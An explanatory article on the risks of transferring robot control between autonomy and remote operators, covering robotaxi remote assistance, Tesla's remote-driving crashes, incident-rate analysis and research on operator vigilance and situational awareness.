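# Risks when control of a robot passes between autonomy and a remote operator

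## Control modes and the stages of a handover

Many robots, including robotaxis, uncrewed aircraft and robot arms, work autonomously most of the time, with a remote operator on standby. When the software cannot handle a situation, the operator advises it or takes control, and the robot then resumes working autonomously. A handover is any transfer of control between the software and the operator.

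Tesla has run a ride service without drivers in Austin, Texas, since June 2025. Karen Steakley (2026), in Tesla's letter to Senator Edward J. Markey, described what its remote staff may do when a car needs help, for example because it has stopped behind a broken-down van. The car sends a help request, which joins a queue, and Tesla's internal software assigns it to an operator. The operator first tries milder measures, such as setting a new waypoint or nudging the car a short way forwards or backwards. If these fail, the operator may take direct control as a last resort, provided that the connection is good, the car's systems are healthy and the car is moving at 2 mph or less (a later passage of the letter requires a standstill). The operator then steers around the van at no more than 10 mph, and the autonomy resumes the trip once the car is clear. The letter lists no conditions for returning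 control to the autonomy.

### Who controls what

Control passes from autonomy to a human operator in a takeover and returns to autonomy in a handback. Both change the control mode, the setting that determines which functions the human controls and which the robot controls. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) splits driving into sensing, planning and acting, and sorts published designs by which of these the human replaces or influences. Four modes cover most of these designs.

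| Control mode | Who perceives | Who plans | Who moves the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| Remote assistance | Robot, sometimes with a human correction | Robot, with human suggestions or approval | Robot |
| Shared control | Human and robot | Human | Human, but the robot can override |
| Teleoperation | Human | Human | Human |

In full autonomy, a person may still watch from afar but can do little more than trigger an emergency stop. In remote assistance, the person can do more, but the robot still controls its own motion. Engineers take their vocabulary here from SAE J3016, which grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. According to *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021), the standard defines remote assistance as the "event-driven provision, by a remotely located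 human, of information" that helps a trip to continue. In the designs that Majstorović and colleagues surveyed, the operator might click waypoints on a camera image, choose among several paths that the vehicle has computed, or draw a polygon around a falsely detected obstacle to mark the area as free.

In shared control, the operator drives with a steering wheel and pedals, while a controller on the vehicle checks each command and overrides any that would cause a collision or take the vehicle off the road. One surveyed design continuously increases the automation's share of authority as the estimated risk of the operator's steering rises. Control can then shift between the operator and the automation from one second to the next without anyone requesting a handover.

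In teleoperation, a remote operator directly commands the robot's motion. When the robot is a road vehicle, this is called remote driving. (Majstorović and colleagues use "teleoperation" more broadly, for every kind of remote support.) The vehicle sends video and other sensor data over a mobile network, and the operator sends back steering angle, throttle, brake and gear. This mode still works when the autonomy's perception has failed, because the vehicle's software does not have to understand the scene. But safety then depends on the delay and stability of the network, and on an operator who sees the surroundings only through a display.

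The control mode can also change the vehicle's formal level of automation. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that a level 4 vehicle, which drives itself and can reach a safe stop without human help, stays at level 4 while it receives advice. Under a remote driver it drops to level 1 or 2, the levels for ordinary driver support.

The distinction between remote assistance and remote driving is less clear than these definitions suggest. With trajectory guidance, for instance, the operator sets a path and a speed and the vehicle follows them. Majstorović and colleagues count this as remote driving, and so does *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024), although the operator never touches the vehicle's low-level controls. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of ways to guide automated vehicles through road works, describes the transition between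 the two categories as fluid. Even drawing the polygon around a false obstacle is hard to classify as assistance. Under the SAE standard, recognising objects is part of the driving task, which the vehicle alone performs during remote assistance, so strictly a remote assistant may classify an object but may not pass the classification on to the vehicle. A company's claim that its staff "only assist" therefore depends on which definition it uses.

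### How a handover begins

In a planned handover, both sides have time to prepare, and control passes when the receiving side is ready. In a forced handover, the current controller cannot continue, and control passes whether or not anyone is ready to take it. Tesla's low-speed rule makes takeovers more likely to be planned, because the car has nearly stopped before a human is allowed to use the controls.

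Most robotaxi takeovers would start with the robot. Its software detects a situation outside its operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for, and sends a request. Human input does not always follow. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote in his letter to Markey that Waymo's cars send requests even when they could confidently proceed, and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent has answered.

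A human can also start a takeover after noticing that the robot is about to go wrong, but any delay in noticing delays the takeover. In *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025) call the time between a robot needing help and a person identifying that need "SA latency". Some robotaxi companies do not use this kind of takeover at all. Tesla's operators cannot connect to a car at will, and Waymo's agents do not watch cars expecting to step in.

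The third possible trigger of a handover is a lost data link, and its effect depends on who was driving. If the link fails while the autonomy is driving, the autonomy keeps control but can no longer fall back on the operator. If it fails during teleoperation, the vehicle suddenly has no driver, and the onboard system has to take over. In one system that Majstorović and colleagues describe, the operator sends the path in segments of a few metres, and the vehicle stops at the end of the last segment if no further one arrives. In another, the software turns every movement of the wheel and pedals into a short trajectory that ends in a standstill. Both systems bring the vehicle to a safe, stable stop, which road rules call a minimal risk condition, and neither requires the autonomy to resume the trip.

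### The stages in order

A full cycle, from autonomy to an operator and back, has eight stages.

1. A trigger: the road ahead is blocked, a sensor fails, or the robot reaches the edge of its operational design domain.
2. The request. Its content varies a good deal. Motional's robotaxis come to a safe stop first and then send the remote agent a description of the situation together with a proposed plan, which spares the agent from starting with a blank screen.
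3. The operator's orientation, in which the operator works out where the robot is, what surrounds it, what it was doing and why it stopped.
4. Transfer of authority. The robot's motors stop following its own planner and start following the operator's commands. At Tesla the operator has to pass a hardware-based identity check before connecting at all, and the car's software has to grant direct access.
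5. Stabilisation, the first moments of control. The operator learns how the machine responds, with the delay of the link on top, and if the robot is moving, somebody has to hold it on course in the meantime. A takeover from standstill leaves very little to stabilise.
6. Operation: the operator drives around the van.
7. The handback, in which the operator releases the controls and the autonomy accepts them.
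8. The robot's re-orientation. Majstorović and colleagues write that a vehicle back inside its operational design domain can continue "fully automated as before". Its surroundings, however, are no longer as before, and the software has to catch up with everything that changed while a human was driving.

Forced handovers compress or skip stages. An operator who receives a moving robot without warning has to orient, accept authority and stabilise the robot all at once. When the link drops during teleoperation, the sequence jumps from operation straight to the seventh stage, with no request and no chance for the operator to leave the robot in a convenient place. Remote assistance shares only the first three stages, after which the operator sends a message instead of taking the controls as a remote driver would. This is not a handover by the strict definition, but the operator still has to understand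 the scene before giving advice, and can get it wrong.

### What the operator and the robot each need to know

The third stage requires situational awareness. Senaratne and colleagues use Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a scene, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen next.

The operator who connects to the robotaxi behind the van needs all three levels. At the level of perception, the operator sees a van with its hazard lights on, an empty oncoming lane and, in the rear camera, a cyclist. At the level of comprehension, the operator understands that the van has broken down, so waiting will not help, and that the only way round it crosses the centre line. At the level of projection, the operator foresees that the cyclist will draw level with the car at about the moment it pulls out, and should therefore let the cyclist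 pass first. An operator who stopped at comprehension would know the cyclist was there but would still steer into the cyclist's path.

The awareness an operator needs changes with the situation. Senaratne and colleagues interviewed 16 people who work regularly with robots, and argue that a person can know very little without harming the team's performance while a capable robot copes with an easy environment, but needs to know a great deal when the environment is hard or the robot has little autonomy. They therefore object to the common assumption that an operator should ideally know everything at all times. They trace missed, late and mistaken actions to gaps between the awareness a person has and what the situation requires. Interviews can establish that such gaps occur, but not how large they are. On this account, a takeover is difficult because within seconds the operator goes from needing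 to know almost nothing to needing to know nearly everything an ordinary driver would.

Researchers also apply the idea of situational awareness to robots. The robot needs an up-to-date estimate of its position, its surroundings and its task. Suppose the operator has driven the car past the van and releases the controls. The autonomy's last plan began behind the van, but the car is now in front of it, perhaps at an angle and partly in the oncoming lane. The software may have tracked the cyclist for part of the manoeuvre and then lost sight of them behind the van. If the operator changed a waypoint, the route is different too. The software needs a correct estimate of all this before it moves off, just as the operator did before taking control.

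A 2024 Waymo video, cited by McNamara, shows a vehicle with a sound estimate of this kind. A remote agent had suggested a route, but the car waited because its software had detected a cyclist about to enter the proposed path. However, the car had been under its own control throughout, so it had no period of human driving to make up for.

### Who advises and who drives

On 3 February 2026, Senator Ed Markey wrote to seven US companies that operate automated vehicles to ask what their remote staff do. All seven replied, and six said that their staff cannot drive the vehicles.

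| Company | What remote staff may do, by the company's own account | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice when a truck requests it | No |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve those that the vehicle proposes | No |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | No |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No |
| Tesla | Advise, change waypoints, nudge the car over short distances | Yes, as a last resort, up to 10 mph |
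| Waymo | Answer the car's requests, suggest paths | No, but see the 2 mph tool below |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | No |

Aurora's position is typical of the six. Its software acts on a suggestion "only if and when it can find a way to do so safely" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla, the exception, argues that letting an operator drive the car out of a bad position avoids the wait for a first responder or Tesla employee to arrive and move it manually.

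Waymo is harder to classify. It has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep from a lane of a fast road onto the shoulder, at 2 mph and at fixed steering angles. Waymo does not call this remote driving and says that nobody has used the tool outside training. The difference from Tesla's nudge command looks small. But in 2025 Waymo had an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, examine whether its agents' work met the industry's definition of remote assistance, and it reports that the audit confirmed its practice follows the industry guidance. Legislators have begun to rely on the same distinction. A California law that takes effect in July 2028 separates remote drivers from staff who only assist, and Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026) gives Tesla as the example of remote driving and Waymo as the example of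 assistance.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often its staff step in, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the number of requests per mile or, in Tesla's case, the number of takeovers. Motional did say that help with unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now, but without a total, these shares show what the agents deal with, not how often.

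The companies also said that their software would disregard dangerous advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, however, cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, which found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. The software controlled the vehicle's motion throughout, as the definition of remote assistance requires, but the operator's mistake still affected how the vehicle drove. Markey's office asks whether delayed images or unfamiliarity with US traffic rules misled the operator, but doesn't reach a conclusion.

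## Why handovers carry more risk than steady operation

To say that handovers carry more risk than steady operation is to say that more incidents happen per minute around a handover than between handovers. A single accident during a handover is not enough to show this, because robots have accidents in every control mode. To check the claim, an analyst needs the number of incidents and the number of minutes both inside and outside the handover windows. A handover window runs from the request (or, if there was no request, from the moment control changes) until the new controller has steady control of the robot.

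### A worked example

Suppose a robot hands over control once every 10 hours and each handover window lasts 2 minutes. The windows then take up 2 minutes in every 600, or 0.33% of the time. Suppose also that 10% of incidents happen during these windows. For a fleet with 100,000 hours of operation and 100 incidents, these made-up figures give the following rates.

| | Incidents | Minutes | One incident every |
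|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the windows | 10 | 20,000 | 2,000 minutes |
| Outside the windows | 90 | 5,980,000 | about 66,400 minutes |

Minute for minute, an incident is about 33 times as likely inside a window as outside. In general, if a share *p* of the incidents falls in a share *f* of the time, the ratio of the two rates is

*p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) / *f*

which here is 0.111 × 299, or about 33.

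Even with a ratio this high, handovers can nearly always go well. The fleet had 10 incidents in 10,000 handovers, or one per 1,000. An operator who handled one handover a day would see an incident roughly every three years, and might reasonably conclude that there was no problem. Most of the fleet's incidents also happened outside handovers, so flawless handovers would have prevented at most 10 of the 100.

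The ratio depends heavily on the length of the window, even when the robots and their accidents are the same. If all 10 incidents happened in the first 30 seconds and the analyst used a 30-second window, the ratio would rise to about 133. A 10-minute window would add 8 minutes of ordinary operation per handover, and the ratio would fall to about 7. An analyst therefore has to choose the window before looking at the incidents and state it alongside the ratio, which means very little without it.

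### What could raise the rate

The most ordinary cause is that handovers tend to happen in difficult situations. A robot asks for help when a road is closed, a gap is narrow or a sensor has failed, and even a skilled driver in the car would have more collisions in these conditions than on an open road. If this were the only cause, better handovers would not reduce the risk, because the situation would be just as dangerous without a handover.

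The new controller also tends to have less information than the old one. An operator who has just connected may not have noticed a cyclist the autonomy has been tracking, and when the operator hands control back, the software lacks information the operator has gained. Such gaps can cause harm even without a handover, as in the Waymo school bus case.

The transfer itself can fail too. The robot may receive commands from both controllers or from neither, or the new controls may be in a different position from the old ones. In 2006, a US border-patrol drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after its pilot switched to a console whose controls were in a different position. Such failures can happen even in easy conditions, such as flight in clear air, and would not happen without a handover.

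Unclear responsibility can make any of these risks worse. Around a handover, the remote operator and the software can both act, and each may leave a hazard for the other to handle. In a robotaxi with a supervisor on board, the supervisor can act too.

A takeover also puts the robot into teleoperation, where the delayed link and the operator's limited view create hazards of their own. These hazards last until the handback, whereas those of the takeover itself should fade as the operator adjusts. An analyst who counts the two together cannot tell whether a company should improve its takeovers or reduce remote driving.

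### How much hard situations could explain

The ratio of 33 in the example could come entirely from hard situations. Suppose that in every 10 hours the robot spends 12 minutes in hard situations, 2 in the handover window and 10 that it gets through alone, and that a hard minute is *h* times as dangerous as an easy one, whoever is in control. If the handover added no danger, the rate relative to an easy minute would be *h* inside the window and would average (10*h* + 588) / 598 outside it, where 10 minutes are hard and 588 are easy. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the ratio that difficulty alone would produce. The rest of the 33 must come from the handover, including any remote driving within the window.

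| Danger of a hard minute relative to an easy one (*h*) | Ratio from difficulty alone | Factor left for the handover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 3.8 |
| 40 | 24 | 1.4 |
| 73 | 33 | 1.0 |

All four rows fit the same accident record. The handover multiplies the danger by 33 in the first row and adds none in the last, where the operator is only present when conditions are most dangerous.

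To find out which row applies, an analyst has to compare hard minutes inside handover windows with hard minutes outside them. Those inside would be 3.8 times as dangerous if the second row were true, and equally dangerous if the last row were true. But this comparison is also biased, because the robot requests help when it predicts that it will fail, so the hard situations it handles alone are probably milder. The analyst would then attribute to the handover some of the risk that came from the difficulty of the situation.

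Randomisation would remove that bias. In borderline cases, where the software's confidence is just low enough to trigger a request to the operator, researchers could send the request in a random half and have the software continue alone in the other half. Any difference in incidents would then come from the requests. Trying this first on a public road would be too risky, but it is feasible in a simulator or on a test track.

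A second design compares operators who have just taken over when they reach a narrow gap with operators who have already been driving remotely for five minutes when they reach the same gap. The situation and the control mode are identical, so a higher collision rate among those who had just taken over would point to the recent change of control. Routine handovers, such as a change of shift while an aircraft flies straight and level, allow a third comparison. The surroundings are easy, so they cannot explain any added risk compared with ordinary flight.

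### Tesla's five crashes under remote driving

Real cases rarely have a comparison group. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has a *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that requires companies operating automated vehicles to report certain crashes to it. For about a year, Tesla blacked out the narrative in every report as confidential. In May 2026 it released all 17 narratives it had filed, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* summarises each one.

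Two of the 17 crashes happened under remote driving, both in Austin. In July 2025, a car stopped at the right-hand side of a street and did not continue, so the safety monitor riding along to supervise it asked for support. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove up the kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026, a monitor asked for help with navigation, and the operator who took over the stopped car drove it straight into a temporary construction barricade. Neither car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

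The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026, after a car stopped on a dead-end residential road and needed help to get out. During the rescue, the car went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump, according to a Tesla filing to NHTSA quoted in Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*.

*Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026) describes two more crashes in August, neither with passengers aboard. In Dallas, a car had stopped on a residential street with a concrete mixer truck on its right and a parked SUV on its left, and it touched the SUV as the operator moved it forward. In Austin, an operator hit a dumpster while driving through an alley between the dumpster and a utility pole.

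| Date and place | Object struck | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Metal fence | 8 mph | One minor injury, no hospital treatment |
| January 2026, Austin | Construction barricade | 9 mph | Scraped front wing and tyre |
| May 2026, Houston | Tree stump | 2 mph | Minor property damage |
| August 2026, Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph | Property damage |
| August 2026, Austin | Dumpster | About 1 mph | Property damage |

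NHTSA's newest release, which covers crashes up to September 2026, adds no sixth crash under remote driving. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025, five of them under remote driving. Motorhead is a newsletter critical of Tesla, but UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*, which relays Electrek's reading of the same data, gives the same total, along with a median speed before the crash of 1 mph and a maximum of 29 mph. The speeds of 8 and 9 mph look fast by comparison, though the median is low partly because other drivers so often ran into a stationary Tesla. Both speeds are also close to Tesla's 10 mph limit for remote driving.

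Haste is an unlikely cause of most of these crashes. As Motorhead points out, in four of the five the car had already stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. (Tesla did not explain why the operator was driving in the fifth, the one in the alley.) An operator who takes over a stationary car can look around before moving off. These operators still hit fixed objects, so they either did not see them or misjudged the distance. Electrek lists delay, limited awareness and the lack of any physical feel for the car as general hazards of remote driving, and each could explain a scraped SUV. However, the published accounts do not include the connection delay or the images on the operator's screen, so choosing between these explanations is guesswork.

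The two earlier crashes also raise the question of responsibility. If, as Engadget reports, the safety monitor was behind the wheel in both, a second person could have braked. Electrek's summaries mention no attempt. The monitors may have assumed that the operator had seen the obstacle, or had no time to react.

Tesla's reports are unclear about who was driving. According to Motorhead, Tesla filed all five with its automated system as "verified engaged", although the narratives describe a remote operator driving. In two of the five, Tesla left the remote operator out of the driver-type field. The mismatch is reversed in the Houston filing, where Tesla coded the driver as remote but called the same person a "remote assistance operator" in the narrative.

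Tesla's other reports suggest how much the surroundings contributed, because its autonomy had similar crashes in similar places. In January 2026, one of its cars came to a blocked alley in Austin, reversed on its own and hit a wooden electricity pole at 1 mph. That month, another Tesla drove itself between a parked tow truck and a parked car on a narrow street, and its mirror hit the tow truck at 4 mph. These crashes closely resemble the ones involving the dumpster in the alley and the SUV in Dallas. Two pairs of anecdotes are far from a controlled comparison, but they show that tight spaces lead to slow scrapes with or without a human at the controls.

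### Why the crash reports yield no rate

Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA can't show how often remote takeovers end in a collision, because they leave out takeovers that end safely. If an operator steers a car out of a dead end and nothing happens, Tesla has no crash to report, and the takeover never enters the data. Lambert writes that every remote takeover in the reports ended in a collision, and Loynds (2026) repeats the point in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. The statement is true, but it would be true however safe takeovers were.

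The five crash reports in NHTSA's files aren't enough to work out how often takeovers by Tesla's operators go wrong, because the rate also depends on the number of takeovers. If operators had taken over 50 times since July 2025, one takeover in ten would have gone wrong, and Tesla should stop the practice immediately. If they had taken over 50,000 times, the rate would be one in 10,000.

In all five cases, the operator drove into something stationary, whereas in many of Tesla's other crashes someone else drove into the Tesla. This selection of reports doesn't explain the difference, because it could also have included remote crashes in which someone else hit the Tesla. The difference is therefore some evidence of the kinds of errors operators make, but not of how often they make them.

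An outsider would need the number of takeovers, which Tesla withholds, to calculate a rate, and preferably the minutes or miles under remote control as well. NHTSA's own data cannot provide a rate either. The agency cautions that it has not adjusted its crash data for the number of vehicles or the miles they drove, because manufacturers hold those figures and do not report them. In a letter to NHTSA's administrator on 31 March, Markey (2026) complained about the industry's secrecy and asked the agency to investigate remote assistance at all the companies. He conceded that remote staff are not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup.

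Five crashes out of 43 is about 12%, which can serve as *p* in the formula above for a rough estimate, with *f* as the unknown share of operating time that Tesla's cars spend under remote driving. If operators drive for 1% of the time, the crash rate under remote driving is about 13 times the rate under autonomy, and if they drive for 0.1% of the time, it is about 130 times. For the two rates to be equal, operators would have to drive for about 12% of the time, which is hard to believe because Tesla calls remote driving a last resort. Tesla's cars therefore probably crash more often per minute under remote driving than under autonomy. But the size of the excess is unknown, and because operators take over mainly where the autonomy is already stuck, the difficulty of those places could account for all of it.

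Even if Tesla published its number of takeovers, the crash rate per takeover would be uncertain because it would be based on only five crashes. With 1,000 takeovers, the best estimate would be one crash in 200, with a 95% confidence interval from about one in 600 to one in 86, assuming crashes are independent. The estimate would also depend on whether Tesla reported every relevant crash correctly, and NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* that the reports may be incomplete or unverified.

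Crash reports from other companies are of little use for comparison. Motorhead found no remote operator driving at the time of a crash in more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021, but both companies say their staff do not drive the cars, so no such crash could have occurred. The reports also do not show that remote assistance is safer than remote driving. If bad advice from an agent caused a Waymo car to hit something, the software would still have been driving, and Waymo could correctly report the crash as one under automated control.

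Crashes after a handback are just as easy to miss. The report form has a field for the type of driver at the moment of impact, but this doesn't show how recently control had changed. If an operator steers a car around an obstacle and releases the controls, and the car hits a kerb under software control ten seconds later, the crash counts as an ordinary crash of the autonomy. To find such cases, an analyst would need the times of every handover and every crash.

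## How awareness decays while an operator only watches

Experiments can measure what an operator knows about the scene on taking control, which crash reports do not show. Since the 1940s, psychologists have had people monitor machines that rarely need intervention and recorded what those people miss. The results apply to operators who continuously watch a robot while it works on its own. Remote staff often do this for pavement delivery robots, search-and-rescue robots and robots in hazardous places, according to *Attune* (2026), which presents a tool for studying robot operators' attention. Other operators, including Waymo's agents, look only when an alert or a request arrives, which causes different problems.

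People who take over a task from automation tend to perform worse than people who were doing the task all along. Three separate processes contribute to this out-of-the-loop problem, not inattention alone, and a remedy for one can leave the others unchanged.

| Process | What degrades | When it appears in experiments | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Detection of rare signals | Within the first half-hour | Share of signals detected, reaction time |
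| Complacency | How often the operator checks the automation | After about 20 minutes of constant reliability | Automation failures missed, direction of gaze |
| Passive watching | Understanding of the situation | Depends on how much the operator decides, with no established time course | Questions during a frozen simulation, decision time after a failure |

### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test around a blank clock face. A pointer moved round the face in small steps, one per second, and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Each participant watched alone for two hours and pressed a key on seeing a double jump, which happened 12 times every half-hour. Mackworth reported in 1948 that participants caught roughly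 85% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and roughly 75% in the second, with little further decline after that. This tendency to detect fewer rare signals the longer a person keeps watch is called the vigilance decrement.

A watcher who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling them from the background, or merely more reluctant to report them. False alarms help to separate the two. If *H* is the share of signals that the watcher reports and *F* is the share of non-signals that the watcher reports by mistake, then sensitivity is

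*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a watcher starts with 85% detections and 5% false alarms, which gives a *d′* of 2.7. If detections fall to 75% and false alarms stay at 5%, *d′* drops to 2.3, and the watcher really is seeing less. If false alarms fall to 2% at the same time, *d′* is still 2.7. This watcher sees as well as before but wants more evidence before pressing the key, and feedback about missed signals might help more than a rest.

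In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched the road for hazards that the automation might not detect. As the drive went on, their detection rate fell steeply and they reacted more slowly to the hazards they did notice. They rated the task as demanding and stressful, and struggled to stay engaged.

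Rice University's *warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a follow-up in which 60 licensed drivers monitored a simulated car without touching the steering wheel or pedals. They watched for vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions or intruded into their lane. Their accuracy fell by between 7% and 21% over 40 minutes, Electronics360 reports. The drop in Mackworth's clock test was about the same size, although the two tasks have little in common apart from waiting.

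The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that experimenters create the vigilance decrement by forcing people to watch something dull. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, replies that similar failures occur in automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. The driving experiments are a weak answer, because experimenters forced people to watch there too. But an employer who assigns someone to a bank of camera feeds for a whole shift does the same. So even if Hancock is right about the cause, laboratory experiments may be a fair model of that job.

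Trained lifeguards become markedly worse at detecting drowning swimmers within 10 minutes of continuous monitoring, regardless of experience, according to *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a 2025 commentary. But lifeguards search a crowded pool, while a robot operator may watch an almost unchanging picture, so the 10-minute figure is not a sound basis for planning operators' shifts.

### Complacency

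Complacency means checking automation less often because it has been reliable. In the standard experiment, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch.

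For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, its reliability alternated between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than those with changing reliability. But when people only had to monitor the system, they detected its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability changed.

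That last result separates complacency from the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's participants had only one task and their performance still declined, while complacency appeared only when other tasks competed for attention. An operator with a single robot and no other duties is therefore mainly at risk of the vigilance decrement, but one who also writes reports or watches other robots can suffer from both.

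When an operator checks a robot less often, problems go unnoticed for longer. Senaratne and colleagues call this delay SA latency. If the operator looks at the robot's feed once every 10 seconds, a fault that can begin at any moment goes unnoticed for 5 seconds on average. If the operator looks once a minute, the average is 30 seconds, and a delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 45 metres in that time.

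Still, it can be reasonable to check less often. An operator who checks a nearly perfect machine every few seconds will almost never find a fault, and will get less other work done. To blame an operator for complacency, a researcher would have to say how often an ideal operator would have checked, given the odds of a failure and the harm it could do. Missed failures alone don't show that the operator misjudged those odds.

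Eye-tracking measures checking more directly than missed failures do. For cars, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that only some earlier studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road. Eye movements may also help distinguish an operator who has turned to something else from one who is still watching but seeing less. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* reports a different pattern for each during a supervisory task.

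Drivers can be late to intervene when automation fails after several uneventful drives. In the simulator study *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026), drivers' trust in a reliable system rose slightly over the early sessions and then levelled off. The system failed at the end of the final drive. Of 22 drivers, 19 intervened only after passing a speed-limit sign, and so broke the limit. Eight of those 19 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two of the 22 hit the obstacle. These late interventions are consistent with complacency, but drivers who had never used the system might have been just as late.

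Seeing automation fail can make people check more carefully, but a single uneventful task may undo most of that extra caution. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised AI agents, software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Some of the agents' work contained defects but showed no visible sign of them. Participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects when the task came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, so the effect may not be real, and the study did not involve robots.

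### Watching without deciding

An operator can watch a robot constantly, notice every signal, and still understand the situation less well than someone who is controlling it. Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system (software that applies stored rules to a problem) helped participants make decisions and left them varying amounts of control. Participants had lower situational awareness under automation, and how much lower depended on their level of control. When the expert system failed, those with low awareness took longer to decide without it.

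Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing. A person choosing a route has to compare the alternatives and their consequences, but someone who only watches the choice can skip most of that work. Complacency of the kind Parasuraman and colleagues found is an unlikely explanation, because the participants had no second task to distract them.

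Awareness is not directly visible, so Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to measure it. A participant works in a simulator until the experimenter freezes it without warning and blanks the displays. The participant then answers questions about the moment of the freeze, and the experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's own record. For a delivery robot waiting at a kerb, the questions might be:

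- Perception: where is the nearest pedestrian?
- Comprehension: why has the robot stopped?
- Projection: if the robot sets off now, will it clear the crossing before the light changes?

The score for each level is the share of correct answers. An advantage of the method is that participants cannot work out the answers from what happened next. But it needs a simulation that can be paused, and it relies on memory, so operators lose marks if they don't remember a detail but know where on the screen to find it. Participants who expect a quiz may also watch more carefully than they would at work.

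A simpler method is to ask people how aware they felt. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) uses the Situation Awareness Rating Technique to compare people as they supervise simulated ground vehicles and aircraft and watch for hazards. It combines these ratings with the NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire. Using the same method for both kinds of vehicle is useful because they place different demands on the person watching. But self-ratings could stay high while awareness falls, because people can lose awareness without realising it. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University study in which drivers using automation overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond, yet recognised hazards more slowly than people who were driving.

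Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern when people controlled a simulated robot arm with different stages of automation, in routine scenarios and in ones where something went wrong. With more automation, participants did better at the routine work and reported less workload, but their awareness was lower. An employer who looked only at routine results and reported workload would have concluded that the most automated version was the best.

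Even a good measure of awareness predicts an operator's performance only roughly. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. An operator who understands the scene poorly may get lucky or take the safe option of stopping, and one who understands it perfectly may still steer badly.

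### Bainbridge's argument about practice

All three processes develop within a single shift. Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist, described a slower problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which tends to be rare and difficult. Because the routine work also kept up people's skills, operators get less practice as the remaining interventions become harder, and they spend the time in between on tiring monitoring. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before, although a manager might expect them to need less.

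The argument applies to takeovers. Suppose better software reduces an operator's takeovers from one a day to one a month. The operator now practises about 12 times a year, and the software probably handles the easy cases, in which a beginner could have learned at little risk. Remote drivers may be worse off than the pilots and plant operators of Bainbridge's time, many of whom had learned to do the job by hand before the automation arrived. A new remote driver may have driven a car for years but has never driven one through a delayed video link.

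Bainbridge's argument is weaker where operators can practise elsewhere, such as on a simulator or a closed track. Waymo's agents have so far used their 2 mph tool only in training. A company can also assign its takeovers to fewer people, so that each gets more practice. The argument also does not establish how quickly skill fades, and an hour-long experiment cannot measure skill lost over several months.

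### Does more automation make recovery worse?

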